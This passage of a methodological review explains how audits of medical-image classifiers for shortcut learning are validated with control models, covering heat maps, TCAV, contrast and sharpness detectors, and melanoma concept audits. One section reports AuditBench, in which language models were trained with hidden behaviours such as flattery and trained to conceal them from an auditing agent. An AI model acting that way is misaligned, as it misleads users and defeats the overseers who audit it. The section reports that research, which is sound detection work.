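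The researchers checked whether each network had learned the signal by adding it to images that lacked it and counting how often the network switched its prediction to the class that carried the signal in training. They used only images that the network had first assigned to another class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time became positive controls, and those that switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class became negative controls. These thresholds separate the two groups clearly but exclude networks that rely only weakly on the signal.

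The team then made heat maps for tagged images and compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the average similarity for the hand X-rays. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Heat map method | Networks that relied on the tag | Networks that ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
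| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation performed best on the positive controls. But it also highlighted the tag more than the other methods did in networks that did not use it, so an auditor who saw a bright tag on one of its maps could easily raise a false alarm. All four methods had difficulty with the blurred background.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers included the planted signal in the list of concepts to test, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. If the signal was missing from the list, the scores for the other concepts did not distinguish the two kinds of network.

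The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. Among participants who had not been warned about such signals, it was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV gave a median of 2. The explanations made unwarned users more doubtful, but not enough to reject a faulty model.

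### Later results

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) found in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that some methods do better. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark diagonal edge to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. For each heat map, they measured how much of the planted signal fell within the most strongly highlighted tenth of the image.

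SHAP, which estimates how much each region contributes to the output, performed best among the methods that work on an existing network. It was very good at finding tags but poor at finding the thin lines. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results, but it is a network that produces its own explanations, so it can't be used to audit a finished product. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the signal, which agrees with the earlier study.

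Sun and colleagues scored only images for which adding the signal changed the network's answer. Their results therefore apply to cases where the signal was decisive, and a weaker influence might be harder to detect.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations contain evidence that people overlook. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to predict whether a network relies on the signal, then tested it on the other 30 of each. On one collection of simple drawn shapes, the classifier was 72–83% accurate with heat maps and 80–89% accurate with lists of the most influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

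The explanations evidently contained information about the shortcut, even for images without the signal. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks with that particular signal. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't train such a classifier, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about unknown signals. The researchers also used no medical images.

### Certified shortcut detectives

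Control tests can also certify a tool for checking datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) examines whether positive and negative images in COVID-19 datasets differ in contrast or sharpness. Both depend on the scanner and its software, and cropping the image can't remove them.

They took 46,894 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, randomly split them in half and altered the sharpness of one half. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart. None of the patients had a recorded finding, so the network had nothing to learn except sharpness. They trained a second kind of detector, for contrast, in the same way.

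Each detector had to pass two exams on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period, so the researchers expected no shortcut:

- On the original images, the detector should fail to separate positive from negative cases, with an AUC close to 0.5.
- After the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, it should separate them almost perfectly. The AUC should be close to 1 if they altered the positive images and close to 0 if they altered the negative ones.

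All five network designs passed. Their AUCs were 0.49 to 0.56 for sharpness and 0.47 to 0.49 for contrast on the original images, and 1.00 or 0.00 on the altered images. The team then applied the DenseNet-121 detectors to four other COVID-19 collections.

| Collection | Sharpness detector | Contrast detector |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
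| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists, clearly contained both shortcuts. A diagnostic network trained on it had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A network trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on images from the other collections.

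Zhang and colleagues concluded that the other three collections had no such shortcuts, but they had set no numerical limit for an AUC "close to 0.5". They describe an AUC significantly different from 0.5 as a sign of a shortcut. Applied literally, that rule would flag BIMCV for contrast, where the confidence interval was 0.55 to 0.57, and MIDRC for sharpness. It would also flag the Henry Ford images used as the clean reference, since the DenseNet-121 sharpness detector scored 0.56 on them. A limit set before testing would have settled whether these results counted as shortcuts.

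The exams also include only a collection without the shortcut and one where it is overwhelming, so they don't show how well the detectors recognise a weak shortcut. A single collection without the shortcut isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The detectors need only images, so an auditor can use them to screen a candidate audit set before running any model on it. They can also check generated images. In a mix of real normal X-rays and generated ones, the contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05, so contrast alone almost completely separated the two.

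### A control that had learned the wrong concept

Planted tags and contrast changes are easy to control, but an auditor may also want to know whether a model uses a natural sign of disease. Rahman and colleagues tested such an audit on melanoma classifiers, but their first attempt failed because of a badly built control.

Their audit uses a generator that produces artificial images of skin lesions. The generator has seven settings, one for each sign on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma, such as an irregular pigment network or a blue-white veil. It produces a lesion with one setting at 0, then again from the same starting noise with that setting at 1. The researchers measure how much the classifier's logit changes between the two images. They repeat this with four combinations of values for the other settings.

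A separate program, trained on dermatologists' labels, scored each sign to test whether the settings worked as intended. Only four of the seven settings raised the score for their own sign more than any other setting did: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation, and regression (scar-like areas where a lesion has shrunk).

Before the first run, the team wrote the success criteria into the code. For each positive control, the sign it had learned had to produce the largest significant positive change in at least three of the four combinations. For the negative control, which was trained on shuffled melanoma labels, the largest effect had to stay below a quarter of the typical largest effect in real melanoma classifiers.

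The audit had two positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for the blue-white veil. The researchers trained each on the quarter of the images with the highest automatic scores for its sign and the quarter with the lowest. The pigmentation control passed in all four combinations, but the veil control failed in all four, so the audit did not meet its own rule.

This is because only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil score of 0.5 or more, so most images in the "high" group had hardly more veil than those in the "low" group. The average difference between the groups was 0.33 standard deviations for the veil, 1.22 for blood vessels and −1.12 for pigment network. A network trained to separate the groups could therefore do so better using blood vessels than using the veil. The audit results fit this explanation, since the blood vessel and pigmentation settings each raised the control's logit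 by 4.9, while the veil setting raised it by only 1.2.

TCAV passed the same faulty control. The researchers had chosen its example images using the same automatic veil scores, so those images probably contained the same mixture of signs as the training images. If the controls and the audit share a labelling error, their results can agree and still be wrong.

### Matched controls

The team then built new positive controls by matching. For a pigmentation control:

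1. Put the scores for the other six signs on a common scale, in standard deviations.
2. Take an image with a high pigmentation score and find the most similar unused image with a low one. Similarity is the distance √(Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ)²), where aⱼ and bⱼ are the two images' scores for sign *j*. Both images must have the same diagnosis, melanoma or not.
3. Keep the pair if the distance is at most 0.5. The researchers allowed 1.0 for regression, which is rare.
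4. Train a network to separate the high images from the low ones.

Across the four signs, the two groups now differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the intended sign and by at most 0.158 in any other. The researchers trained four networks for each sign, three ResNet-50s with different starting points and one vision transformer, and all 16 passed.

These controls still had a weakness, because the program that scored the images for matching had also supplied the labels for training the generator. A mistake in its scoring could affect both steps and produce a pass. The researchers therefore repeated the matching with scores from the separate program that had judged the settings. For regression, this gave only 37 training pairs, fewer than their minimum of 50, so they couldn't test that sign. All 12 controls for the other three signs passed. Repeating the matching reduces the problem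 but doesn't remove it, because both programs had learned from the same dermatologists' labels.

| Method | Controls from first label source | Controls from second label source |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, the team's version | 11 of 16 | not tested |
| TCAV, Captum's default settings | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Regression of logits on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

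The team's TCAV missed five controls, four of which were the vision transformers. It passed 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls, so testing only ResNet-50 models would have made the two methods look almost equally good.

The simple regression did as well as the generated images, although it uses only real images. Its 12 passes with the second label source are circular, because it used the same scores that defined the controls. The other 16 are limited because matching removes most of the correlation between signs, which is what causes a regression to credit the wrong one. On the real melanoma classifiers, which had learned from images where the signs occur together, the regression and the generated images gave conflicting results. A fair test of the regression would need control models trained and audited on images where the signs are correlated.

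### Why 16 passes are not 16 independent results

The four control networks for each sign learned from the same pairs of images. If the heavily pigmented lesions in those pairs also had more hair around them, all four networks could have learned to detect hair. Training another network on the same pairs would repeat the mistake.

Rahman and colleagues therefore count each sign, rather than each network, as one independent piece of evidence. If all 16 passes were independent, a detection rate below 83% would be unlikely. With only four independent passes, the rate could be as low as 47%. The 12 controls from the second label source cover three signs, so for them the rate could be as low as 37%. To learn more, an auditor would have to build controls from different images or for additional concepts, since more starting points would add little.

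### Networks trained on shuffled labels

The single negative control passed easily when effects were measured in logits, but not when they were divided by the standard deviation of each model's outputs on real images. Its largest effect was 0.091 logits, compared with a typical 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. But its outputs were nearly all the same, with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the classifiers. After dividing by these standard deviations, its largest effect was 0.47 times the typical value for the classifiers, above the limit of 0.25.

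The researchers trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels, for a total of 18, to see how often the audit would give a wrong result. The rule for positive controls requires only that the target sign have the largest positive and significant effect. Four of the 18 networks met it for pigmentation (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 48%) and 1 met it for pigment network. No network can meet the rule for two signs, so at least 5 of the 18 (28%) would have been wrongly accepted as having learned a sign they were never taught.

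Testing for statistical significance didn't prevent these errors, because the output of a network trained on random labels still depends on the image. If that output rises slightly when a lesion gets darker, it will do so for nearly every generated lesion, and a test across lesions will find the effect highly significant. The test shows that a network responds to the edit, but not that it responds more than a network that has learned nothing about melanoma.

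The team dealt with this by calculating a standardised margin:

margin = (effect of the target − largest effect of any other sign) / standard deviation of the model's logits on real images

If a network has a pigmentation effect of 0.06, a next-largest effect of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.12, pigmentation ranks first, but the margin (the difference between the two effects divided by the standard deviation) is only 0.08. A control with effects of 6 and 2 and a standard deviation of 4 has a margin of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation also helps with real controls whose outputs vary little. Three of the pigmentation controls changed by only 0.3 to 0.9 logits, yet their margins were 0.63 to 0.99.

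For pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation, 23 of the 24 matched controls had a larger margin than any of the 18 networks trained on shuffled labels. The regression controls had margins close to zero, so their passes under the ranking rule are weak evidence. The researchers chose to compare margins after seeing the results. The largest margin among 18 networks is also an uncertain cut-off, because up to about 15% of new shuffled-label networks could exceed it.

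### When the edit changes several concepts

The pigmentation setting raised the separate program's pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the streak score by 3.2 and the veil score by 7.2. It counted as a pigmentation setting only because no other setting raised the pigmentation score more. A classifier that used the veil and ignored pigmentation could therefore respond strongly to this setting.

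The study's main finding about real classifiers is that the pigmentation setting raised the melanoma logit in all 21 of them, by an average of 3.12 in the 15 trained on the ISIC 2020 collection and 4.01 in the six trained on HAM10000. The team compared six of the ISIC classifiers with the shuffled-label networks. Relative to the spread of the logits, the effect was about four times as large in the ISIC classifiers as in the shuffled-label networks.

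To find what caused the effect, the researchers related the logit changes to the measured changes in all seven signs and in colour. The veil accounted for only 3–18% of the effect. Pigmentation and overall colour accounted for more, but all the measured changes together explained only 10–29% of the variation in the logits. The classifiers evidently respond to something that this setting changes, and pigmentation is probably part of it. The controls can't show how large a part, because they tested the same setting with the same side effects.

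### Do the rates apply to the product?

The main objection to control models is that they may differ too much from the deployed product. The company may have used a different network design, sharper images and far more data, and the product's shortcut may be weaker or mixed with others. An audit that detects the shortcut in 95% of control models could still miss it in the product.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user. They taught some models the behaviour with documents describing it and others with example conversations. They also trained every model, by one of two methods, not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model and tried to identify its behaviour.

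With the most successful tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 87% and 83% of attempts on the two groups of models taught with documents. Its overall success rate was 58%, which implies about 31% for those taught with conversations. An auditor who had tested only the models taught with documents would have greatly overestimated the detection rate for the rest, even though the behaviours were the same. Medical classifiers don't learn to hide their shortcuts, so the gap could be smaller in imaging, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

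Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent in a full audit. The control test should therefore cover the entire audit, including the radiologist's interpretation of the results.

The objection matters more when the audit finds the known shortcut than when it misses it. If an audit misses a strong shortcut in a simple network that the auditor trained, a clean result for a commercial product deserves little trust. If it finds the shortcut, the auditor has shown that the images and the method can detect one, but not that they will do so in the product.

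### Making the controls more like the product

Several kinds of variation would make it more likely that the measured rates apply:

- Different network designs. The TCAV failures on vision transformers would have stayed hidden if all the controls had been ResNets.
- Weak shortcuts as well as strong ones. Rane and colleagues did this when they planted a microscope artefact in 0% to 90% of melanomas.
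- Shortcuts of different shapes. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used faint noise over the whole image, a square in a fixed place and a square in random places. Heat maps that find a square may be useless for the noise.
- Natural shortcuts. By selecting real X-rays, an auditor can make drains predict collapse without drawing anything on the images.
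- A second source of labels for building the controls, to reduce the risk that the controls and the audit share the same mistakes.

The auditor should report the detection rate for each type of control. If it is 95% for two types and 40% for a third, the average of 77% would be misleading if the product resembles the third. A stricter test is to choose the flagging rule using two of the types and measure the rates on the one left out, leaving out each type in turn. If the rates hold up each time, they are more likely to hold for a type the auditor has never tried.

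False alarms are harder to count on real images. A network trained as a negative control for drains may have learned another shortcut, such as the scanner, and an audit that reports that shortcut would be correct. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this problem by using artificial pictures of shapes. They gave certain groups of images wrong labels in training so that the network would fail on them. Because they knew every such group, they could calculate the false discovery rate, the share of reported groups that match no real failure. That isn't possible with real X-rays, because nobody has a complete list of the groups on which a network fails. Their networks also got almost every image in those groups wrong, which makes the failures much easier to find than a modest drop in sensitivity.

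For an audit of real images, the practical solution is to count false alarms only for the concept under test and investigate anything else the audit reports.

### When only the product's outputs are available

An outside auditor can still use control models, since training them requires no access to the product. The melanoma audit uses only logits. The auditor should use the same kind of output from the controls as from the product. If the product returns only flags, the auditor should convert the controls' scores to flags before counting changed answers. Standardised margins are then unavailable, so the audit has to use the share of answers that change after an edit. The auditor can compare that share with the share that change after a neutral edit, as Xing and colleagues did with random edits of chest X-rays.

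If the product returns scores, the auditor can also use them to build a rough positive control. The auditor converts the scores to logits, adds a fixed amount, such as 1, for every image with a drain, and repeats the statistical comparison. The smallest amount that the audit flags shows how much additional reliance on drains the set can detect. If that amount is 2, a clean result is weak evidence against smaller effects. For a negative control, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the drain labels among images with the same diagnosis and count how often the audit still finds a difference.

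These checks use the product's real outputs, which avoids some of the transfer problem, but they test only the size of the set and the statistics. Because the auditor adds the drain effect by hand, the checks can't show whether an edited drain looks real to the product. Shuffling the labels also breaks any link between drains and unrecorded differences, such as the severity of the collapse, so the checks miss the false alarms that those differences cause.

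The developer could provide a much closer match by retraining the product with a planted shortcut, using the same design, data and software. The auditor would then test both versions without knowing which is which. This would require only the models' outputs, so the developer wouldn't have to reveal its training images or weights.
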